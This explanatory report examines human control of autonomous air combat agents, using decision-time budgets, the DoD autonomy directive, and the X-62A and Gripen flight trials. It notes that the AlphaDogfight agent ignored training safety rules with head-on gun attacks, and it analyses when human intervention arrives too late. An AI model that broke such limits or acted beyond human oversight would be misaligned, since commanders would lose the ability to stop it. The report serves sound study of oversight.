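# Human Control of Autonomous Air Combat Agents That Act Faster Than People Can

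## What are autonomous air combat agents, and who commands them?

An air combat agent is software that flies a combat aircraft and chooses its tactical actions without moment-to-moment human input. Researchers have written about automating air combat since the early 1950s, but agents first flew a real fighter in mock combat this decade, using a modified F-16 called the X-62A. The US Air Force has since ordered two types of collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets built to fight while directed by the crew of another jet, and other countries are building their own.

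An agent can issue new commands several times a second, faster than a person can notice, understand and object to them. Most of the difficulty over control comes from this difference in speed. Many governments and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control", a disputed standard that requires humans to have real, not just formal, control over the use of force.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that critics of military AI often leave it unclear which system they mean, and that an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. A program that recommends targets to an analyst in an office raises different problems from one that steers a jet.

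### What the agent takes in and puts out

An agent repeats a short cycle of reading a list of numbers and computing an action. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the list covered the aircraft's own position, velocity, attitude, airflow angles, fuel and thrust. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that the agent's output was four continuous controls: aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. An agent won a fight by keeping its opponent inside the zone where its weapon scored damage until the opponent's "health" score reached zero.

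That was combat within visual range, close enough to see the opponent. Beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with sensors and long-range missiles, designers tend to give the agent coarser choices. The agent in *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2023) chooses among six actions: patrol, commit to an attack, abort, break away, fire, or support a missile already in flight. The agent in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) reads fourteen numbers, including its remaining missiles and the distance and closing speed of the nearest enemy. It then picks one of ten tactical commands, and a separate flight-control module carries it out.

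*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a research simulator in which the agent acts every 0.4 seconds. Each time, it can request changes of up to 45 degrees in heading, 80 metres in altitude and 80 metres per second in speed, and it answers yes or no to firing. The learned part chooses only when to fire, and ordinary simulator code then picks an eligible target and an available missile. The phrase "the agent decided to shoot" can therefore describe quite different divisions of labour.

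Agents in such work get much cleaner inputs than pilots get in war. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) points out that in the X-62A's DARPA flights the agent received the opponent's position and motion directly, as perhaps fewer than 100 values, rather than having to work them out from sensor returns. Real radar-warning receivers raise false alarms, and infrared sensors can lose an aircraft against a low-contrast sky. A win with perfect knowledge of the opponent therefore doesn't show that an agent could find or recognise one using its own sensors.

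### Learned agents and scripted autopilots

The Sperry Corporation built the first autopilot in 1912. It used measurements of heading and attitude to move the elevator and rudder. A common modern type compares the aircraft's actual state with the desired one and corrects in proportion to the error, while also accounting for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. Scripted tactical programs also follow set rules, but they apply them to tactical decisions, such as turning away from an inbound missile. Because people wrote these rules, a person can trace any given turn to the rule that caused it.

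Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of rules. The designer writes a reward function, which adds or subtracts points for what happens in a simulated fight, and a training program adjusts the agent over many fights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In Sun and Tan's simulator, the reward is a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, whose terms include tracking geometry, safe altitude, missile hits, survival, the final result and a penalty for firing twice at the same target. Their software runs a one-against-one fight about 104 times faster than real time on a desktop computer, so a day of computing simulates more than three months of combat.

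Search sees learned agents as attractive because they typically cope with more varied situations than agents following explicit instructions. He also notes that agents trained to imitate human pilots may be easier to interpret. The drawback of training by reward is that people choose the incentives, the simulator and the practice opponents, but nobody chooses the manoeuvre, so a commander who asks why the aircraft turned left may find no written rule that explains it.

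Aircraft in service will mix both kinds of software. Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force official in charge of buying fighters, distinguishes *flight autonomy*, the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft flying, from *mission autonomy*, which directs it as a weapon system (Autonomy Global, *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*). The term "air combat agent" refers mainly to the second, though a failure in the first can also destroy the aircraft. A General Atomics prototype crashed in April 2026 because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026).

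The Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. Six companies hold contracts, and three of them (Anduril, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace) are competing to become the main supplier, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The Air Force is due to choose by summer 2027. It has therefore ordered the jets before deciding which agent will fly most of them, and its contract announcement doesn't specify how much of the software will be learned and how much scripted.

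### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an F-22 pilot is directing two CCAs over the sea, and one of them detects something ahead on its radar. Software turns a series of radar returns into a track, with a position, speed and course. Computers have done this work for decades, and nobody proposes returning it to people.

Identification is harder. The track might be an enemy fighter, a friendly fighter with a broken transponder or an airliner off its route. Evidence comes from electronic identification signals, the radar signature, the flight path and reports from other aircraft. Software can combine this evidence to label the track, but people have to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough to justify shooting.

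The decision to fire includes choosing the target, the missile, and where and when to launch. After launch, the aircraft may have to "support" the missile by continuing to track the target and sending the missile updates. In one case that Sun and Tan simulated, an AIM-120, the standard US long-range air-to-air missile, took 28 or 36 seconds to hit a target 16 nautical miles away, depending on the guidance method. They offer this as a rough check on their model, not as a measure of the real weapon. The last step is to assess whether the missile hit and whether another is needed.

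Software can perform all of these steps, at least in simulation. The dispute is over which ones it may perform without human approval. Current US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023), does not count a weapon as autonomous if an operator decides which targets to engage. Software may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home the missile in. Human control over an engagement can therefore consist of a single act of selecting targets, with software performing the steps before and after it.

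### Which human?

At least four people or groups could reasonably be called "the human in control" of that engagement. *Commander* here means any of them, because each has some authority over the agent's use of force.

The *pilot directing the aircraft* is the nearest person in command. This pilot gives the CCAs their tasks and may approve or stop a shot, with seconds or at best minutes to do so, while also flying the F-22 and trying to stay alive.

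An *air battle manager* sits at a radar console in a command aircraft or on the ground. This officer sees more of the battle than any pilot, assigns fighters to targets, and often supplies the identification a pilot relies on to fire.

The *mission commander* plans and leads the whole formation. Before take-off, the commander sets the routes, patrol areas, priorities and conditions for turning back. Some mission commanders fly in the formation, so one person may be both mission commander and pilot.

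The *staff who write the rules of engagement* are further back. These rules are orders stating when, where and against whom force may be used. Operations officers and military lawyers draft them, and a senior commander approves them, perhaps weeks before the flight. These people never see the track on the radar, but if the rules declare every aircraft in an area hostile, they have done much of the identifying in advance.

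A person on the ground may become a fifth candidate for directing CCAs. The Air Force is developing a portable ground-control system for them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

Official statements rarely separate these roles. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". The same announcement quotes General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, saying that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible only if the operator's decision can take the form of parameters set beforehand. It matters a great deal who sets them and how long beforehand. The Defense Department's directive separates the roles more carefully,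 assigning separate duties to the people who authorise the use of a weapon, those who direct it and those who operate it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe the human's role in an engagement. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for a person to approve the engagement. With a human *on the loop*, the system goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, it selects and attacks targets with nobody able, or expected, to step in. If the pilot is busy and does nothing, the aircraft holds its fire with a human in the loop but shoots with a human on the loop.

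The U.S. Department of Defense classifies weapons rather than operators' roles. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon is a subtype of autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

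A single CCA could fall under any of these headings, depending on its settings and orders:

- The pilot marks four approaching fighters and orders an attack, and the CCA works out the order and timing of its shots. This is semi-autonomous use with a human in the loop, because the directive counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group.
- The pilot tells the CCA to protect itself. It picks out threats, shows each one on the pilot's display and fires unless the pilot objects. This is operator-supervised use, with the human on the loop.
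- The CCA flies beyond radio range under orders to attack any fighter of a given model inside a marked area. This is autonomous use, with the human out of the loop. Naming a model of aircraft does not count as selecting a target.

The Air Force says it wants only the first, and that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". However, the two vocabularies match only loosely. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can still be semi-autonomous under the directive, even if no one can call it back. Its operator goes from being in the loop to being out of it at launch.

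### The aircraft on order

In June 2026 the US Air Force gave production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44. The contracts cover the first three production lots, and the Air Force expects to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a target in September of at least 500 in service by 2032, in a speech that also introduced the names Vengeance and Fury. The Air Force eventually intends to field about 1,000. It had planned to pay roughly $30 million for each, a third of the price of an F-35, and officials say actual costs are running lower.

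Both types had test-fired an AIM-120 by the end of November 2026 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*), but neither is in operational service. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 2 December that the aircraft should enter service around the end of the decade and that F-22 pilots are first in line to direct them from the cockpit, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47.

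Other countries have comparable machines or plan to get them. Boeing Australia and the Royal Australian Air Force fired an AIM-120 missile from the MQ-28 Ghost Bat at a target drone in December 2025, as Everstine reported in *Aviation Week*. Turkey's Kizilelma had fired a radar-guided air-to-air missile shortly before. Britain has announced a programme called Storm Fighter and a fighter drone called Brontanax, while the Netherlands has joined the US effort to acquire prototypes. China showed one such design, the FH-97A, at the Zhuhai air show in 2022 and paraded several uncrewed combat aircraft through Beijing in September 2025.

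The number of CCAs one person will direct is still unsettled. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, initially planned for at least two per fighter, a figure he called "somewhat arbitrary" in remarks quoted in Janes' *Aiming high*. Trevithick cites later proposals ranging from three to eight per fighter. At those ratios, four F-22s would take 12 to 32 uncrewed aircraft into a fight, and the four pilots would be the people nearest to every shot.

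## How much time does a human have to decide in air combat?

How long a pilot has to decide depends on the decision. Flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable and inside its structural limits, runs in milliseconds. Manoeuvre decisions, such as tightening or reversing a turn, take about a second. Weapon release takes seconds to minutes, depending on range. Mission decisions, such as where to patrol and when to go home, take minutes to hours. The common claim that air combat is now too fast for people leaves out these distinctions, although the boundaries between the four layers are approximate.

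### Flight control and manoeuvre

The agent in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* had three low-level policies, each trained for one style of fighting. A selector chose the active policy 10 times a second, and that policy moved the controls 50 times a second. An adult takes about a fifth of a second to press a button after seeing a flash. In that time, the agent would issue ten control commands and run its selector twice.

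Nobody proposes that a person should approve commands at that rate, and pilots handed part of this layer to automation some time ago. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash. It helps most when the pilot can't respond, for example after blacking out in a hard turn.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It is a form of run-time assurance, in which a simple, checked program watches a more complex controller and takes control when the aircraft nears a forbidden state. In these flights the "complex controller" was a human test pilot. The program mixed the pilot's command with a backup command, a level turn through 180 degrees:

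command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight is λ = e^(−βh), where h is the remaining safety margin and β sets how abruptly the program steps in. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As h falls to 0 at the limit, λ rises to 1 and the backup turn takes over. When the pilot deliberately tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700 feet, the program kept the aircraft between them. It passed all 14 test points, although in the test of g-force limits, where it capped the pilot's command, the measured load briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. At this layer, software already overrides pilots without their approval, and people's role is to choose the limits.

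Air combat manoeuvres unfold more slowly than the agents' update rates suggest. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) set a trained strategy against a copy of itself in simulation. One side decided every 0.25 seconds, and the other every 0.1, 0.25, 1 or 4 seconds. At the three shorter intervals, the two aircraft destroyed each other. When the second side decided only every 4 seconds, it lost. This is a small test of one strategy, but deciding ten times a second brought no visible advantage over deciding once a second.

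### Weapon release and mission

In a gun fight, firing is part of the manoeuvre. The AlphaDogfight rules scored damage when the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet ahead and inside a two-degree cone extending from the attacker's nose. At 2,000 feet that cone is about 70 feet wide. An opponent crossing it at 500 mph stays inside for about a tenth of a second, unless the attacker's nose follows. No commander could approve such a shot as the chance arose, so permission would have to come before the fight closed to gun range.

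Combat with long-range missiles takes place at distances of up to 100 kilometres and develops more slowly than a dogfight, according to *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024). A pilot can see another aircraft at roughly 12 kilometres on a clear day, and fights beyond that distance have become standard, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). Pilots in these fights mostly avoid violent manoeuvres to save energy. Agents may still update quickly, as Sun and Tan's does every 0.4 seconds, but the situation hardly changes between most updates.

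Choosing when to fire is the hard part. *PoKER* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2025) explains the zones that a fighter's computer calculates for this purpose. The outer boundary is the greatest distance at which the missile can reach a target that does nothing to avoid it. The no-escape zone begins further in, and there the missile should hit unless the target takes particular defensive action. Inside a minimum range, the fuse has no time to arm. Between these boundaries, pilots get little help in picking the best moment, especially as the target may turn unpredictably. The PoKER model tries to provide that help by estimating the probability of a kill.

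A human can think while the opponent flies from the outer zone to the inner one. Waiting can help, because a later shot is harder to escape. It is also risky, because the opponent has missiles and is making the same calculation. In Scukins and colleagues' version of this dilemma, an early shot can give away the shooter's position, while a late one can let the enemy shoot first.

Mission decisions allow even more time. *Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch Based on Beyond Visual Range* (2022) limits its simulated battles to 30 minutes, which it gives as a typical length for such engagements. In that time, a commander can move a patrol area or send an aircraft home, and can usually change the order if it was wrong.

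### How quickly people respond

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Participants took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after subtracting the delay in the equipment. People took more than twice as long when they had to choose between two buttons. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), also by Woods, Wyma and colleagues, participants pressed one button for a blue P and another for anything else. They averaged 550 milliseconds, or 504 among those aged 25 to 31, and about one response in fifteen was wrong. Participants took about 575 milliseconds to reject a letter that shared the target's colour or shape, compared with 527 for one that shared neither.

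More options generally mean more delay. Hick's law, from experiments that the psychologist William Hick published in 1952, describes the relation:

T = T₀ + a log N

Here T is the average reaction time, N is the number of equally likely options, and T₀ is the time any response needs for seeing and moving. The constant a sets how much time extra options add. Because the relation is logarithmic, every doubling of N adds the same amount of time, so going from two options to four adds as much as going from four to eight. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* prefers this form to Hick's own, T = a log(N + 1). *Information Theory and Cognition* explains that Hick added the one because he counted "no signal" as a further possibility. With a logarithm to base 2 and illustrative values of 0.2 seconds for T₀ and 0.15 for a, two options take 0.35 seconds and eight take 0.65.

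Having more options may slow trained pilots much less. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which the number of options did not affect well-practised people's reaction times. In *Effects of directional uncertainty on visually-guided joystick pointing*, Berryhill, Kveraga and Hughes found that joystick reaction times rose only slightly as the number of possible targets increased from two to eight. Either way, Hick's law concerns tenths of a second, and understanding the situation takes far longer.

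Responding to even a simple instrument can take a pilot about two seconds. In *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, airline pilots in a moving simulator took about that long to respond to an artificial horizon, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level. The more experienced group was nearly half a second slower than the other. Pilots may also miss one of two alerts that arrive almost together. In *Attentional Blink in Pilots and Its Relationship With Flight Performance*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed rapid streams of signals to 30 military pilots and 29 other people, and both groups were worse at detecting a second target that followed the first by 180 to 450 milliseconds.

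A commander reviewing a proposed shot has to work out whether the track is hostile, whether the rules allow the shot, and whether a friendly aircraft is behind the target. This takes more judgement than telling whether the wings are level, and none of these experiments measured it. People resuming control from automation can also need many seconds just to understand what is happening again.

### The time budget

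The decision window runs from the first notice of an intended action to the last moment at which an order could still change it. Latency, the delay between sending a signal and its taking effect, uses up part of the window, and the human uses up more:

spare time = decision window − (link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting)

Link delay counts in both directions because the notice has to reach the human and the order has to get back. If the result is negative, the human can still send the order, but it will arrive too late to have any effect.

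In a close pass during its 2023 dogfights, the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 mph, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. If 1,200 mph is the closing speed, the gap shrinks by 1,760 feet every second and would close in about 1.1 seconds. A choice the pilot has practiced takes half a second, which seems to leave about 0.6 seconds.

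The aircraft also needs time to move. Pulling 7 g for half a second shifts it by about 28 feet, slightly less than an F-16's wingspan. The order must therefore arrive half a second before the pass, which cuts the spare time to about 0.1 seconds, assuming no link delay and no time for understanding. A person who took the airline pilots' two seconds would need to start at 4,400 feet. The safety pilots on board the X-62A were watching the whole approach, but someone who first learned of the problem from an alert at 2,000 feet would still have to work out what was happening.

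The next example is a missile shot beyond visual range, with invented but plausible numbers. Two formations fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, so they close at 600. A CCA's software recommends a shot at 70 kilometres, and the pilot directing it judges that firing any closer than 40 kilometres would be too dangerous. The formations close those 30 kilometres in 50 seconds. Suppose the link adds 1 second of delay in total, and the pilot takes 2 seconds to notice the recommendation, 15 to understand it, 5 to decide and 2 to act. That makes 25 seconds, which leaves 25 to spare. The pilot could therefore take up to 40 seconds to understand the recommendation and still fire in time.

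The same person would be too slow in an ambush. Suppose nobody detects the enemy until it fires from 30 kilometres away. Scukins and colleagues' simulated missile accelerates to Mach 4, about 1,180 metres per second at high altitude. If the target is flying towards the missile at 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 20 seconds. A 25-second response would come about 5 seconds after that, and the aircraft would also need time to turn away.

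| Seconds | Close pass | Planned missile shot | Ambush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision window | 0.6 | 50 | 20 |
| Link delay | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noticing, deciding and acting | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Understanding | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Spare time | 0.1 | 25 | −5 |

The time a person needs to understand the situation matters most in the two missile cases, and it is also the least certain estimate. With a clear display, it might be only a few seconds. An ambiguous track near an airliner's route could take more than a minute to understand, which would be too long even for the planned shot. The sensible response in that case is to hold fire, and a commander can arrange this by having the system not shoot if the person doesn't answer.

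### What delay does to a dogfight

A person could try to keep control of the manoeuvre layer by flying the aircraft remotely. *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency* (Thirtyacre, 2021) tested how delayed controls would affect a pilot in air combat. Twenty-nine fighter pilots each flew 12 one-on-one fights in a virtual-reality simulator, 348 in all, against a computer-flown opponent on its "expert" setting. Software delayed the pilots' control inputs by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 seconds, and the pilots were not told which delay was in use. Each pilot flew two fights at every delay, and the order of the delays varied between pilots. One fight began head-on, 3.5 nautical miles apart, with both aircraft at 450 knots, and the other began side by side, 2,000 feet apart, at 250 knots.

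Thirtyacre scored position instead of kills. A pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it got +1, and a pilot directly in front of it got −1. He averaged three readings taken late in each fight, with these mean results:

| Delay (seconds) | 450-knot start | 250-knot start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
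| 1.25 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

A delay of a quarter of a second made no statistically significant difference, and pilots often failed to notice it. With longer delays, they rolled past the angle they wanted, corrected, and overshot again. At 0.75 seconds and above, they also had trouble with airspeed. In the faster fights, scores levelled off between 0.5 and 1 second, probably because a pilot could hold one steady turn and adjust only how hard to pull. Thirtyacre had planned to test longer delays, but in a preliminary trial, delays of 1.5 seconds or more caused severe control problems and several crashes into the ground.

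Real satellite delays fall within this range. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, a later journal article by Thirtyacre, gives typical delays of 0.25 to 1 second each way. The delays in his experiment cover the round trip, so the comparable satellite delays are 0.5 to 2 seconds. The shortest would put a remote pilot in the third row of the table, and the longest would exceed the delay at which his pilots crashed.

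The average scores stayed positive even at 1.25 seconds, but the pilots had the better aircraft, pulling up to 11 g while the opponent never exceeded 7.3 g. Thirtyacre expects that between equal aircraft the same loss would leave the delayed pilot in serious trouble, though he did not test this. He left out sensors and missiles, and he excluded one pilot who had lost sight of the opponent and sometimes hit the ground. Individual skill also varied widely, and one pilot averaged 0.67 at the longest delay, better than the group's average with no delay. Pilots also had only an hour in the simulator, which gave them little chance to learn how to compensate.

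The experiment concerns steering, where every late correction creates the need for another. Delays don't compound this way when a human approves a missile shot, so a one-second delay takes up only one second of a window that may last 50 seconds.

### Which decisions can a person still review?

Flight control has been too fast for people to review since long before learned agents. Manoeuvring is also too fast for a person to check each choice before it takes effect. Human pilots can still dogfight because they anticipate, which lets them do much of the understanding before they have to act. Someone supervising an agent has to work out what it is about to do, and why, before objecting. The supervisor can still order the agent to break off, but that ends the whole fight rather than correcting a particular turn.

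Mission decisions nearly always leave time for human review, but for weapon release it depends on the circumstances. A commander can review planned long-range shots, at least one at a time. A pilot who needs 25 seconds for each shot could review only two in a 50-second window, which may be too few because some proposals give one pilot eight aircraft. Gun shots and responses to an ambush leave no time for review.

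Air combat as a whole is not too fast for human decisions, but ambushes give some support to the argument that speed will force humans out. An opponent also has every reason to create more of them. Stealth, jamming and longer-range missiles all shorten the time between first detection and the last moment when an order is useful. The enemy therefore partly controls how long a human has to decide on weapon release, and a commander who counts on having 50 seconds also needs orders in place for when there are only 20.

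## What have flight trials shown about human control of air combat agents?

Agents first flew a real fighter in December 2022, and uncrewed fighters have fired air-to-air missiles since late 2025. In the piloted trials, people in the cockpit had a switch to disconnect the agent and never had to use it during the dogfights. In the missile firings where companies or air forces have explained who gave the order, a person on the ground or in another aircraft told the uncrewed jet to attack. These trials are good evidence that agents can keep to limits people set beforehand, but weak evidence that a person could stop an agent mid-fight, because the published results include little about that.

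### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019 to develop combat software that pilots would trust, and chose dogfighting as the test problem. In August 2020 it held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from several teams fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winning agent, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot who flew in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset.

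The conditions heavily favoured the agent. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position and motion at every moment, while the pilot had to keep the other aircraft in sight and judge its movement by eye. Defense News reports that the agents had also not yet learned the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, or the rules that fighter pilots follow in mock combat. The winning agent made frequent head-on gun attacks, which US training rules forbid because the two aircraft could collide.

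The only person in the fight was the agent's opponent, and nobody supervised the agent or could call off an attack. The 5–0 score therefore measures only fighting skill, under favorable conditions. DARPA also had a practical problem, because an agent that flew a real jet this way might well have destroyed both aircraft.

### The X-62A dogfights

DARPA had planned to try its agents on small-scale aircraft next, but it went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Skipping the small-scale tests saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In early December 2022, four teams (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) flew their agents on the X-62A over several days. The agents controlled the real jet against simulated opponents,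 using simulated weapons. Ryan Hefron, the Air Force officer who managed ACE, reported no major problems, though the results differed somewhat from the simulations.

More flights followed in April 2023, and in September the X-62A spent two weeks in mock fights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, with no real weapons fired. Some fights began with the X-62A at a disadvantage. The testers had it defend at first, let it attack once they were confident it was safe, and finished with the two aircraft flying nose to nose. The pass within 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph happened in this last stage.

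Before any of this, the ACE team had to teach its agents the kinds of rules that the AlphaDogfight winner had been free to ignore. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a Pentagon update that lists these rules. The safety requirements covered the aircraft's flight limits and avoiding collisions with the ground or other aircraft. The requirements that the Pentagon calls ethical covered the training rules for mock combat, the zones in which an aircraft may use its weapons, and a clear line of fire.

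Designers can penalize rule-breaking in the agent's reward, or they can add run-time assurance to block forbidden commands. A penalty makes violations rarer but does not rule them out, whereas run-time assurance works even when the agent has learned badly, provided the assurance software itself is sound. Officials have mentioned both trained compliance and encoded safety algorithms, but have not explained how much the X-62A relied on each. They acknowledged that the work came "in advance of formal verification methods", which would prove mathematically that such software will always obey. The evidence that the agents would obey was that they had done so thus far, including in flight. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video saying that the X-62A never violated the norms that human pilots follow for safe flight.

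Engineers changed the agents constantly during the trials. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023 and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Engineers sometimes finished a revision within a day and sometimes loaded new software while the jet was in the air.

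Two pilots rode in the X-62A during the dogfights. They monitored its systems, switched between agents to compare them, and could disconnect the agent with a safety switch that worked independently of it. Kohler explains that lack of independent control was one reason test organisations had prohibited machine learning in such flights. The pilots never used the switch during the dogfights.

Officials would not disclose how many fights the X-62A won, and Breaking Defense reports that they cited national security. James Valpiani, who then commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, said only that the agents had "performed well in general". Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, had been less guarded in December 2023, when he told a conference after a DARPA briefing on contests between crewed and uncrewed fighters that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not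 specify whether he meant the flights, simulations or both, and the structure of the test could explain much of the AI's success.

### What an unused switch can tell

It is tempting to conclude that an agent must be controllable if two test pilots watched it dogfight for two weeks and never had to disconnect it. The conclusion runs together two kinds of control. One is the ability to set limits that the agent then respects. The other is the ability to step in when it does not. The X-62A flights support the former. On the latter they offer very little, as a simple product shows:

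chance of an uncorrected failure = chance that someone needs to intervene × chance that the intervention comes too late or doesn't work

Fights in which no one needed to intervene help estimate how often the need arises. But since no one tried to intervene in an emergency during these fights, they provide almost no evidence about how likely such an intervention is to succeed.

Even the need to intervene is hard to estimate from so few flights. If all 21 had been independent tests of one unchanged agent, and that agent required a takeover on 13 per cent of its flights, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no takeovers. Each flight may have included several fights, which would make the estimate more precise, but Kohler's account gives no number. The estimate is also less certain because only some of the 21 flights were dogfights against a real aircraft and several different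 agents flew. Engineers also kept rewriting the software, so a good result one week might not apply to the version that flew the next.

The test conditions also made the safety pilots less likely to need to intervene, and made intervening easier. The testers chose the range, the opponent and the order of the manoeuvres, and they moved on to riskier manoeuvres only after easier ones had gone well. The opponent was a colleague who was trying to win a practice fight but wasn't trying to confuse the agent's sensors or jam its radio. The safety pilots had few other tasks and sat inside the aircraft, where they could feel a turn tighten and see the other jet without waiting for a radio link. A pilot directing several CCAs from an F-22 would have none of these advantages.

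Safe passes in which the pilots never used the switch also don't show that they could have used it in time to prevent a collision. In the earlier close-pass calculation, even a practised response left only about a tenth of a second to spare. If an agent had turned the wrong way in the final second, their aircraft might have hit the F-16 before either pilot moved.

The pilots may also have left their switch alone because one of the X-62A's automatic protections had corrected an agent first. The aircraft has three decades of safety systems behind it, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, and the testers added more for the dogfights. An outsider would need to know how often each protection activated to interpret the pilots' restraint, and Kohler's account of the dogfights doesn't include this.

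The pilots swapped one agent for another during flights, so handovers evidently worked under ordinary conditions. But a planned handover in steady flight only tests whether the switch works. In an emergency, a person must also notice the fault, understand it and act in time.

The testers responded to much of this criticism by saying that they never set out to prove that agents were ready for combat. Hefron described the purpose as demonstrating that "we can safely test these AI agents in a safety-critical air combat environment". Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that anyone who sees only a dogfighting jet "misses the point". Dogfighting was a hard and dangerous problem that forced the team to work out how to put learned software into a real aircraft, and the lessons would apply to any other task. On this view, asking who won is also a mistake, because the testers could learn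 as much from a fight that the X-62A lost as from one that it won.

The record supports this reply. Before these flights, test organisations had kept machine learning away from flight-critical controls. The ACE team found a routine that allowed its use there. They trained the agent on the rules, checked it in simulation, flew it with an independent way to disconnect it, then fixed what went wrong and flew again. However, that routine relied on people in the cockpit, and it was a method for testing agents safely, not for commanding them in war. Valpiani himself pointed out that there was no way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning, partly because such software's reasoning can be opaque.

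The distinction matters because the flights influenced what the Air Force bought. Kendall has said that ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with CCAs, according to DefenseScoop. A CCA has no one on board to disconnect anything. When the General Atomics prototype crashed in April 2026, no safety pilot was aboard to feel that the jet was handling badly. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) notes that the company's aircraft stayed on the ground for about a month. The fault was in flight control, not in a combat agent, but the crash shows how much the X-62A trials depended on having people aboard.

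### Later flights with a pilot on board

The X-62A's mock combat continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that Kendall rode in the aircraft that May as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 mph. He had told senators beforehand that he and the pilot beside him would just be watching. The ride showed that a senior official was willing to trust the agent with his life, but it was a single flight and tested his confidence more than his ability to intervene.

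Europe's best-known trial tested an agent in combat beyond visual range. The German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew Helsing's Centaur agent on a Gripen E, a single-seat fighter, three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the third flight, the opponent was a real aircraft, a Gripen D. Saab said Centaur carried out complex manoeuvres by itself and cued the pilot to fire. A safety pilot was on board for all three flights.

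Centaur therefore steered the aircraft while the pilot kept the decision to shoot. This split suits long-range combat, which often leaves a person time to consider a launch. But by the time a cue appears, the agent has already chosen the geometry, so the pilot must either accept the opportunity or quickly work out what is wrong with it. A trial that counted how often pilots rejected poor cues would provide better evidence about human control than one that showed the agent could fly well.

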